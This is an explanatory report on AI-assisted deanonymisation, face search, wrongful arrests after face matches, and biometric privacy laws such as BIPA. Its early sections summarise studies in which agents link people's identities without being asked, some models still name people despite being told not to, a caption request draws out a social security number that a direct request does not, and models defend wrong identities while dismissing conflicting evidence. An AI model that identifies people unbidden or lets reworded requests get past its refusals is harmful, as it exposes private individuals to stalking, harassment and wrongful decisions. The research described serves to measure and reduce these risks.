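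*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, March 2026) reported that AI agents also did better than a classical method on the sparsest version of the Netflix task, recovering 79.2% of identities compared with 56.0%. In another test, agents sometimes linked people's records without being asked to identify anyone, so a user who asks only for a summary of two datasets could be given someone's name.

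*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, is the main test with pictures. It covers 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. The tasks include deciding whether different pictures show the same person and linking a face to a place and then to an identity. Of more than 50 models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored highest on these linking tasks, at 87%. A version an eighth of its size scored almost the same, so even quite small models can do these tasks.

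The models were given all the evidence and had to choose among at most 40 people. Real searches involve far more candidates, most of them irrelevant. In February, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real search in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using only text. After removing names and links, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum.

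Their software summarised each person's writing, found the most similar accounts, compared the best candidates in detail and gave a confidence score. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%, and similarity search alone found 4.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the detailed comparison, which an investigator would once have done by reading.

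People who reveal more are easier to find. In a separate test on film discussions, with 90% of its matches correct, the software linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Running the whole investigation

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as web search, and decide its next step from what it finds. Lermen and colleagues had one search the web to identify 338 Hacker News users from an anonymised description of each. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. All 338 users had once linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

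Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) tested newer agents in October. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. They removed names and other direct identifiers, and blocked the Reddit pages from the search results. The best five of 15 set-ups, which included versions of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, each identified 47–48% of the people. They took an average of between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview.

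Three models that anyone can download also identified 15–28% of the people without web search, using what they had learned in training. Blocking an agent's access to people-search sites would therefore not protect everyone. Like the Hacker News users, these people had put a lot about themselves online, so the results do not show what share of the public an agent could find.

Masking names is weak protection too. Wen and Li took a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had already de-anonymised, and used standard software to hide the remaining names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still succeeded on 85% of them, because details such as a job description alongside a project and a date were enough.

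None of these tests started from a stranger's photograph and ended with a score. A July 2026 review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, covered only one paper on investigating images. Companies may release such products before researchers test the full process, since Clearview AI's prototype already combines a face match with automated background research. The separate results suggest that an agent could do the linking well enough to be useful if a face search engine supplied the name.

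### Inability and refusal

A model that doesn't identify someone may be unable to, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request or changing models, but neither helps if the model lacks the ability. InternVL3.5 clearly lacked the ability when it gave wrong names for Messi.

Sun and colleagues separated inability from refusal by also counting only the questions each model answered.

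| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 was right about as often as the other models when it answered, although it looks weakest in the first column. The questions it refused may have been harder, in which case its 91% accuracy on those it answered overstates its ability. Its refusal rate also depended on factors unrelated to privacy. The rate rose from 30% to 68% when the researchers increased its reasoning, and at the middle reasoning setting it was higher in Chinese than in English.

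The wording of a request also affects whether a model discloses personal information. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models forms filled in with invented personal details. GPT-4o always refused a direct request for the social security number on a form, but disclosed it 60% of the time when asked for a caption. The study was reposted in June 2026 but first appeared in 2025. It tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, and several generations of models have replaced these, so the percentages don't describe current models. The task was also to read a number off a form, which is much easier than identifying someone.

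Newer models don't reliably refuse to identify people from text. When told to identify the subject of an interview, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right person in 95% of Wen and Li's sample at its highest reasoning setting. The rate fell to zero when they added an instruction not to identify anyone. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.7 Flash still named the right person in 50% of interviews. Among all responses that withheld a name, the agent had already found the name in 37%, and 58% still described the person in some detail.

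Models may also underrate the risk from clues that identify someone only in combination. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) had eight models rate the privacy risk of 6,736 images from 0 to 1. The reference ratings came from a formula that counted 22 attributes and gave the most weight to those that identify a person on their own, such as a face or passport number. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked the images fairly well but rated most risks too low, especially the intermediate ones. When told to treat every face as anonymised, Gemini often rated sensitive medical scenes close to zero. A safeguard that made the same error would block a passport but allow clues that identify someone only in combination, such as a nurse, a park and a greyhound.

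Developers have restricted face identification since the first widely used multimodal models. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot blurred faces in uploaded pictures, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. That year, OpenAI described GPT-4V's refusals about people in images as "fairly broad but imperfect". OpenAI's usage policy, as quoted by Chen and colleagues, banned inferring personal data "without complying with applicable legal requirements". Such a rule permits any inference that complies with the law, which in many places allows a good deal.

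OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, says that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This claim is about harmful requests in general, and results for identifying people could differ. Developers can also do little to enforce their rules on a model that anyone can download and run.

### How a fluent dossier hides a wrong link

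A face search engine shows the user a list of pages, and record linkage can give the odds that two records match, whereas a multimodal model writes paragraphs. In the flat viewing example, it might report that the applicant "attended a rent protest and has previously faced eviction, suggesting a history of disputes with landlords", even though those facts are about two different women. The mistake makes the sentence more coherent, because the eviction seems to explain the protest, and the letting agent can't tell from the report that one fact is much more weakly linked to the applicant than the other.

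Models can also find reasons to support whatever identity they are given. *Contrastive Privacy* (May 2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who was in an obscured photograph that included Leonardo DiCaprio. The model confidently named two other people, but once it had his name, it could find features that supported it. A user who asks a model to confirm a suspected match may therefore get a persuasive argument whether or not the match is correct.

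Agents sometimes keep a name despite contradictory evidence. When Wen and Li replaced some details in the interviews with false ones, several models noticed the conflict, attributed it to transcript errors and kept the same name. The name was correct, and the other details still pointed to it. But an agent that dismissed conflicts this way would also keep a wrong name. When an agent had the right person in its search results but chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

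A model's confidence labels help users pick out correct names, if they know how far to trust the labels. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only names that the model marked "high" or "very high" raised the share that were right from 18–45% to 89–97%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for only 44% of the names it marked "high", compared with 97% of those it marked "very high". A user who switched models and kept the same cutoff could get a much larger share of wrong names without noticing.

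Test results can also look better than real searches because everyone in the test is findable. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave a wrong name for about 7.4% of its 338 profiles, and they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary users. Suppose that an operator runs it on 1,000 profiles, of which only 100 belong to people as findable as those in the test and the rest can't be found at all. The agent would name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly:

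$$\frac{67}{67+74} \approx 48\%$$

In the test, 90% of the names were right. All 141 dossiers might be equally well written.

A better dossier would list each claim separately, with its source and the reason for thinking it is about the same person. The letting agent would then see that only a name linked the applicant to the eviction suit.

### When a model's reading becomes a score

Someone reading a description of a photograph can allow for vague or mistaken details, but not once the description is reduced to a score. If there is a cut-off, a small difference in score can lead to a person being refused.

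Gemini 3 Pro gave different names for the people in the obscured photograph when the researchers repeated the question. Ratings can vary in the same way. Suppose a model rates applicants' photographs for "reliability" with a pass mark of 50, and repeated ratings of the same photograph have a standard deviation of 5 points. An applicant whose ratings average 52 would fail about 34% of the time. Averaging nine runs would reduce that to about 12%, at nine times the cost, but would not correct errors the model makes every time.

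The wording of the instructions also matters. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash chose the right one of four risk levels for 40% of images when it had no guidance, and for 70% of the same images when the instructions explained the levels. A company could therefore change many people's scores just by editing its instructions.

Newer models interpret images more accurately, but this solves only part of the problem. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat the young adults' average at telling real portraits from generated ones. The models were worse calibrated than the people, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would miss the errors the model made with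 high confidence.

### Does a lower cost change who gets investigated?

Lermen and colleagues' agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name once failures are counted. They say the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but they don't estimate the cost of the investigator's time. If an investigator charged $50 an hour and took three hours, the work would cost $150, about 40 to 150 times as much as one run of the agent.

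There is good evidence for the view that models only speed up an existing practice. Lermen and colleagues say that models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and the students who guessed private attributes were not far behind the models. Private detectives, journalists and stalkers could already find a specific target. Someone who knows a person's name can also buy a cheap people-search report without AI, so models save much less when the person is already easy to look up.

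The opposing view is that cost decides who becomes a target in the first place. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about photographs, warning that automation makes covert location tracking possible on a large scale. In simple terms, a search is worth running when

$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that it improves the operator's decision, $V$ is what the improvement is worth to the operator, and $c$ is the cost. Suppose that a landlord expects a dossier to prevent one bad letting in 200, saving $4,000. Each dossier is then worth $20. The landlord would never pay an investigator $150 for it, but would gladly pay $4 to have an agent check everyone who comes to a viewing. The harm to applicants whom the agent confuses with someone else appears nowhere in the landlord's calculation.

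The second view is more convincing for people like these applicants, who were never worth an investigator's time, because the agent removes much of the effort that gave them "practical obscurity". But that view is still a prediction about behaviour, since these studies measured what software can find, not whom people chose to search for.

Checking the results is still expensive. If a person spent half an hour verifying each dossier, at the same assumed rate, that would add $25 to a $4 search and make it unprofitable for the landlord in the example. This gives operators a reason to skip the check.

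## Which harms are documented?

Wrongful arrests are the best-documented harm from face search because they leave warrants, jail records and lawsuits. Other harms are harder to trace. A woman whose stalker found her through a face search engine may never learn how he did it, and nobody records who stayed away from a protest for fear of being identified. More accurate software should reduce wrongful arrests, but it would also help stalkers. The table therefore lists harms caused by errors separately from those that occur when the system works correctly.

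| Harm | Mistake needed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a face search | Yes | Established: at least 16 known US cases |
| Refusal because of someone else's record | Yes | Established in court; error rates measured for credit reports |
| Harassment of sex workers and other strangers | No | Established by press reports, but nobody has a count |
| Punishment of protesters | No | Established in court |
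| Avoiding protests or public places | No | Surveys and indirect measurements |
| Rejection everywhere by the same software | Not always | Measured in software tests, rarely in real decisions |
| Abusers tracing partners who have fled | No | Plausible but unmeasured |

### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from its lawsuit on behalf of a Florida man, lists 15 publicly known cases in the United States by July. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case about arrests based on a face match alone, so the total is at least 16. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man called "Nick" who may be a seventeenth. Other counts are lower, such as the nine or more cases as of March 2026 reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition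 Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

The true number is probably higher, because people often don't find out that a face search led to their arrest. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Public defenders at Legal Aid in New York know of a man who spent a month in custody in 2022 after a face match, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The city's police deny making any false arrests based on face matches.

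Sixteen cases is very few compared with the two million searches that Clearview AI reported for 2023 alone, but many searches lead to no arrest, so the comparison is a poor measure of the risk to someone whom a search does pick out. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the force ran 100 searches in 2023, and one of them led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. One case is too few to establish a rate, but it suggests that the national comparison could be badly misleading.

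Nine of the first ten people in the publicised US cases were Black. Higher false match rates for Black people may explain part of this, but the places where police used the software may too, since they include Detroit, where most residents are Black. More recent cases include several white people.

### Angela Lipps

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, outside her home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. She says in her lawsuit that she had never been to the state, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

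Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph on a fake ID, not a picture of the woman who had presented it at the bank, and their software returned a social media picture of Lipps. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) notes that the department uses Clearview AI. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo also searched with the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A thief can put anyone's picture on a fake ID, so even a perfect match would not have shown that Lipps was the thief.

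A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, and she became a suspect. Lipps says she and the woman in the video differed in build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo police had the same lead for a fraud in their own city, but decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. FindLaw points out that Fargo prosecutors applied for a warrant and a judge approved it, so several people had a chance to stop the case.

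Lipps spent more than five months in custody, though not all of it was due to the face match. Tennessee first held her over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, and she contested her extradition. She couldn't pay the $100,000 bail in North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car.

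Zibolski banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition, but he would not apologise to Lipps while the investigation was open. She sued for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Robert Dillon

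Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU lawsuit, is a crabber in Fort Myers. In November 2023, more than 300 miles away in Jacksonville Beach, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. The following account comes from Dillon's complaint, whose claims no court has yet tested.

An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was blurred, turned away and partly in shadow. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for it in a face recognition system and told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that it had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That figure was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The message apparently didn't mention any other candidates. One database available to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so at a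 false match rate of one in a million, a search of it would produce about 38 false matches.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. The restaurant's manager later picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy during the incident. She had also called the suspect a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived 300 miles away.

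O'Connell also checked licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. He left this out of the warrant application, along with the phone call, the word "regular" and the distance. After a judge signed the warrant in August 2024, a deputy arrested Dillon in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but his mugshot stayed online.

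Police say they had more than a face match. In Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, they say two witnesses picked Dillon from photographs, but the complaint mentions only the manager. Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would throw out an officer who brought him only a face match.

### Why the checks failed

A second witness would have helped less than it seems, because a face search can bias a photo line-up. Police put the suspect's photo among photos of people who look like him. If a face search picked him because he resembles the culprit, he will usually look more like the culprit than the others do, even if he is innocent. The witness may then choose him because of that same resemblance. Police showed witnesses this kind of line-up in more than half of the 15 cases on the ACLU's list.

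The effect on the evidence can be large. The odds that the suspect is guilty, once a witness has picked him, are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Suppose the suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 67%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it rises only to 29%. These percentages are invented, but a detective who treats the second case like the first will be much too confident.

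Checks that don't depend on appearance avoid this problem, and police often skipped them. In Dillon's case they apparently never asked McDonald's for the suspect's mobile order, which could have led to a phone number or payment card. Yu and Wessler describe other examples in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

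Officers asking for a warrant sometimes knew little about the face search behind it. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list, and a member ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the match came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, which made an unverified search result look like police evidence. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

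The software chose the suspects, and Dillon and Williams would have had no connection to either crime without it. Defenders of the technology can fairly say that people made these mistakes, since most police policies already describe a match as only a lead. But those policies did not stop officers from accepting a name with a percentage beside it, which is tempting under deadline pressure.

### When the search finds the right person

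The clearest example of mass harassment comes from Russia. In 2016, users of the forum Dvach identified sex workers and pornographic actresses from their pictures with FindFace, an app that matched faces to profiles on the social network VKontakte. They published the women's real names and sent the pictures to relatives and friends. Because the app worked as advertised, the women had no false match to dispute.

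Later cases involve fewer victims or less information about them. In 2023, 404 Media reported on a TikTok account that used face search to identify strangers from viral videos and posted their names for entertainment. In her 2023 book *Your Face Belongs to Us*, the journalist Kashmir Hill describes a man who used PimEyes to find the names of women in pornographic videos. In 2025, a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after his department found that he had used Clearview AI for personal searches.

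A 2023 judgment by the European Court of Human Rights documents harm to a protester. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him and stopped him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration. The European Court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia never confirmed that it had used face recognition, but the European Court accepted that it had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how police had found him so quickly.

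There is much less evidence of harm to survivors of domestic abuse. Someone who has moved and changed her name still has the same face, so a face search could find her if a colleague posts her picture on an employer's website. A stalker who learns an address can use it to kill, as Rebecca Schaeffer's murderer did. But court records seldom mention how a stalker found a victim, and face search companies don't publish their users' searches, so nobody can say how often this happens. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

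### Do people behave differently when they expect to be identified?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activities because they fear being watched. In 2019, the London Policing Ethics Panel asked about 1,100 Londoners how they would react to police using live face recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police were using it. More than half of all respondents still found its use acceptable. People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behaviour, especially when staying away would mean losing something they value.

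Studies of online surveillance measure actual behaviour. Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much the US government monitored the internet. Views of the terrorism-related articles fell by about 20% on one measure. This is good evidence that people avoid some lawful reading when they think the government may notice, although news coverage of terrorism also changed over the same period and may explain part of the fall. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to having their faces scanned, because it is easy to read a different article, while someone who avoids street cameras may have to stay at home.

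The study that comes closest to measuring face recognition's effect on protest uses data from China. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman published it in 2023, using records of local governments' purchases of police AI, much of it face recognition. People protest more in good weather, so the researchers compared how much good weather increased unrest in different places. The increase was smaller in places that had bought more police AI.

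This suggests that the technology suppresses protest, but the mechanism isn't clear. People may have stayed at home because they expected cameras to identify them, which would be a chilling effect, or police may have used the cameras to stop protests before they grew. The study also can't show what would happen where protesters face less severe punishment. A stronger test would vary whether people expect face recognition at a real event and then count how many come.

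### How does one record cause many refusals?

Data brokers and screening companies copy records from one another, so a mistake can reach institutions that have never dealt with each other. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, discovered that a data broker had attributed another woman's drug charge to her. She told *The Washington Post* in 2011 that she had lost a job opportunity and struggled to rent a flat because of the error. The error remained in other companies' copies even after one company corrected its file.

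Matching people to a watch list by name alone can affect many people at once. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The record in his case, which the US Supreme Court heard in 2021, showed that the company had sent businesses reports with such alerts about 1,853 people in seven months.

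Serious mistakes also occur in ordinary credit files. In a 2012 study of 1,001 people, the FTC found that correcting errors moved about 5% of them into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper car loan. A wrongful arrest can also create an inaccurate record. Payne writes that a police report about "Nick" stayed on file even though a judge had ordered its removal. If a background-check company had copied it, he could have lost a job or a flat because of the face match.

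Shared software can have the same effect even when the records are right. Suppose five landlords each refuse 20% of reliable tenants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same tenant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same score and cut-off, the chance is 20%. Each landlord makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

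The shared score also spares some reliable tenants from refusal. If the five landlords made independent mistakes, about 67% of reliable tenants would get at least one refusal, compared with 20% under the shared score. But the harm is much more severe under the shared score, because a tenant refused by every landlord may have nowhere to live, while a tenant refused by only one can apply elsewhere.

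In 2023, Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found this clustering in commercial systems for tasks such as recognising speech and facial expressions. The systems all failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and when one system improved, it seldom started getting those cases right. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Buying scores from two vendors may therefore protect applicants less than it seems to.

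These studies counted errors in test data rather than refusals. To measure the harm directly, researchers would have to follow the same renters or job applicants across many landlords or employers. The companies that hold such data have little reason to share it. One advantage of a shared source is that correcting a person's wrong record there could fix every later decision.

### What are the benefits?

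Identifying abused children is the strongest case for a very large gallery. In 2019, US investigators had pictures of a man abusing a girl but could not identify him. A Clearview AI search found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture, at a stand selling supplements at a bodybuilding show. The investigators still had to trace the company to find his name, which they confirmed before arresting him. He got 35 years in prison. The size of the gallery mattered because a search of mugshots would have failed if he had never been arrested before.

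In 2023, the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security announced 311 probable identifications of abuse victims from a three-week operation that used face recognition among other tools. It did not say how many depended on face recognition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even if the benefit is large, a few specialist units could do these searches without giving access to every police department, let alone the public.

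A face database that covers the general public can also help a defendant. Andrew Conlyn faced a charge of vehicular homicide in Fort Myers because police believed he had been driving in a fatal crash. A stranger had pulled him from the passenger seat, but nobody knew the man's name. In 2022, Conlyn's lawyer found the man using Clearview AI, and prosecutors dropped the charge. This is one well-documented case, but the search depended on a database that included a man with no reason to be in a police database.

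Police have more evidence that face recognition helps solve ordinary crimes. In 2018, New York detectives requested 7,024 face searches, which led to 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. London's Metropolitan Police used live cameras to look for people on watchlists, and reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people. These systems relied on mugshots or limited watchlists, so their results don't show that police need a gallery of everyone's faces.

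Arrest totals don't show how many of those people police would have caught anyway, or how many were guilty. In a 2024 study of 268 American cities, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime fell after police adopted face recognition. But cities chose when to adopt it, and may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time. The study provides some support for a benefit, but it doesn't show how much of the fall face recognition caused.

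Claims about missing people vary even more in quality. Police in Delhi reported in 2018 that they had identified 2,930 missing children in four days. The search needed only two limited sets of photographs, one of missing children and one of about 45,000 children in care homes. The following year, an Indian ministry told a court that the system was less than 1% accurate and could not reliably tell boys from girls. Officials may have been measuring different things, but the police figure needs independent confirmation.

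Preventing fraud often requires comparing only two photographs, such as a bank customer's selfie and the picture on their ID. But finding someone who holds several driving licences under different names requires searching the photographs of every licence holder. New York said in 2017 that such searches had led to more than 4,000 arrests since 2010. They can also match the wrong person. In 2011, Massachusetts revoked John Gass's licence because he looked like another driver, and he had to prove his identity to get it back.

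## Have laws on collecting faces worked?

Laws on collecting faces apply to the capture and identify steps. A face search engine needs a gallery, so a law that stopped companies from building one would protect even people who never learn that someone searched for them. A fair test of such a law is whether it made anyone stop collecting faces, delete them, pay money or leave a market. By that test, a 2008 Illinois statute has done more than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's much broader privacy law, but neither has made Clearview AI delete its gallery.

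### How BIPA works

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. The company may not sell the data and must publish a schedule for destroying it. Photographs are exempt, but judges have generally ruled that face templates computed from photographs are not. So a newspaper can print a picture of a rent protest without asking everyone in it, but a company needs each person's consent to turn the faces into templates.

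Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue. Judge Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI*, a federal appeals court ruling, that they can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs. A court can also order the company to stop. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a theme park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. That ruling matters for face search because few people could prove that a stored template has harmed them.

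In 2023 the same court decided that a company broke the law each time it scanned someone without consent. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated it could owe its workers more than $17 billion for fingerprint scans. A worker who scanned a finger about 1,000 times, or twice a day for two years, could have claimed $1 million even at the lower rate. Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation, which reduces that claim to $1,000. The amendment also lets people consent with an electronic signature.

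The change affects face search less than it affects time clocks. If an engine held 40 photographs of someone, the most that person could claim might fall from $200,000 to $5,000, but everyone else in the engine's gallery would still be able to claim.

BIPA doesn't cover state and local governments, or contractors while they are working for those governments. A company that loses its private customers because of BIPA can therefore still sell to the police.

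### Facebook and Texas

Facebook computed face templates from users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued under BIPA, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. Facebook also agreed to delete the templates of people covered by the settlement unless they gave express consent. That November it went beyond the settlement, shutting down the system worldwide and announcing that it would delete the templates of more than a billion people.

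BIPA led to the payment and the deletions that the settlement required. Its role in the worldwide deletion is less certain, because the company cited public concern and unclear regulation, and was also under a 2019 FTC order that restricted its use of face recognition. The company kept the software that had produced the templates, so it could build a new gallery later.

Hamilton lists three other BIPA settlements, with Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million). Together with Facebook's, they come to $877 million.

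Texas passed a similar consent law in 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general first did so in 2022, suing Meta over the same tagging feature. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, but that deal also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it isn't clear how much of the money was for biometric data. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

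The Texas cases show that a state can collect very large sums without letting individuals sue. But Texas brought no cases for 13 years, and Texans could not sue on their own during that time. People in Illinois, by contrast, began suing Facebook in 2015.

Texas has since amended its law to cover pictures taken from the web. As of January 2026, having a photograph online does not by itself count as consent to a face template, unless the person pictured made it public. This protects someone whose friend posted the picture more than someone who posted it themselves, though a company running a face search engine would find it hard to tell the two apart.

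Both states' laws also affect where companies offer face recognition, even when no one sues. When Amazon added it to Ring doorbells in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, which has its own ban. When Meta began testing face recognition against scam adverts in 2024, it initially left out Illinois and Texas too. Someone arriving for a flat viewing in Chicago is therefore less likely to encounter a doorbell that recognises faces than someone arriving for one in Boston.

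### The ACLU settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing abuse survivors, sex workers and immigrants sued Clearview AI in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Their suit relied on BIPA and sought changes in Clearview's conduct rather than damages.

Clearview settled in May 2022 without admitting the claims. JURIST's *Clearview AI settles lawsuit over facial recognition privacy* reports that the company accepted a permanent nationwide injunction against giving private companies or individuals access to its gallery, paid or free, with limited exceptions. It could still serve government employees acting in their official capacity, but for five years it could not sell to anyone in Illinois, including the state's police. It also had to offer Illinois residents an opt-out and pay for advertisements about it.

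The injunction against Clearview is the clearest case of a law making a face search company stop a practice. A landlord in any US state who wants to look up a visitor can't simply buy a Clearview search. Clearview had already told a federal court in May 2020 that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts, so the injunction mostly made an existing policy permanent. But it told the court this while defending itself against another lawsuit under BIPA, Illinois's biometric privacy law, so the law probably led to that policy too.

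The settlement did much less to remove people from the gallery. Afterwards, Clearview blocked searches of photographs with location data from Illinois and stopped making templates from new ones, according to *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British Upper Tribunal ruling that describes the company's system in detail. Clearview also skipped websites with Illinois IP addresses or with words such as "Chicago" in their web addresses.

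Such a filter misses most pictures of people in Illinois. Social networks usually strip location data from photos when people upload them, and in January 2022 Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images had any. A photo taken in Chicago and posted on a national site would normally get past the filter unless the person in it had opted out.

### The class action and the 23% stake

Other people sued Clearview for money. A panel of judges combined eleven cases into one class action in Chicago. The suit also named the company's founders and one of its customers, the department store Macy's. The class covered everyone in the United States whose biometric data was or had been in Clearview's gallery. Subclasses covered residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, where state law gave people stronger claims.

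Clearview could not have paid the damages if it had lost. The class's lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. Paying $1,000 each to 225,000 successful claimants from Illinois would have taken that entire amount, and the state has more than 12 million residents. The mediator, a retired federal judge, told the court that Clearview couldn't pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

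The two sides therefore agreed on a payment based on the company's future value. If Clearview went public, merged or sold itself, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

Each Illinois resident in the class would get ten shares of the money, residents of the other three states five, and everyone else one. If one in a hundred people in every state had claimed, each claimant would have received about $71 in Illinois, $36 in California and $7 in Ohio, before lawyers' fees.

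The deal placed no new limits on what Clearview could do. None of the eight original class representatives accepted it, and the lawyers replaced them with four others. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general opposed the deal. The trial judge approved it anyway in March 2025, and two class members appealed.

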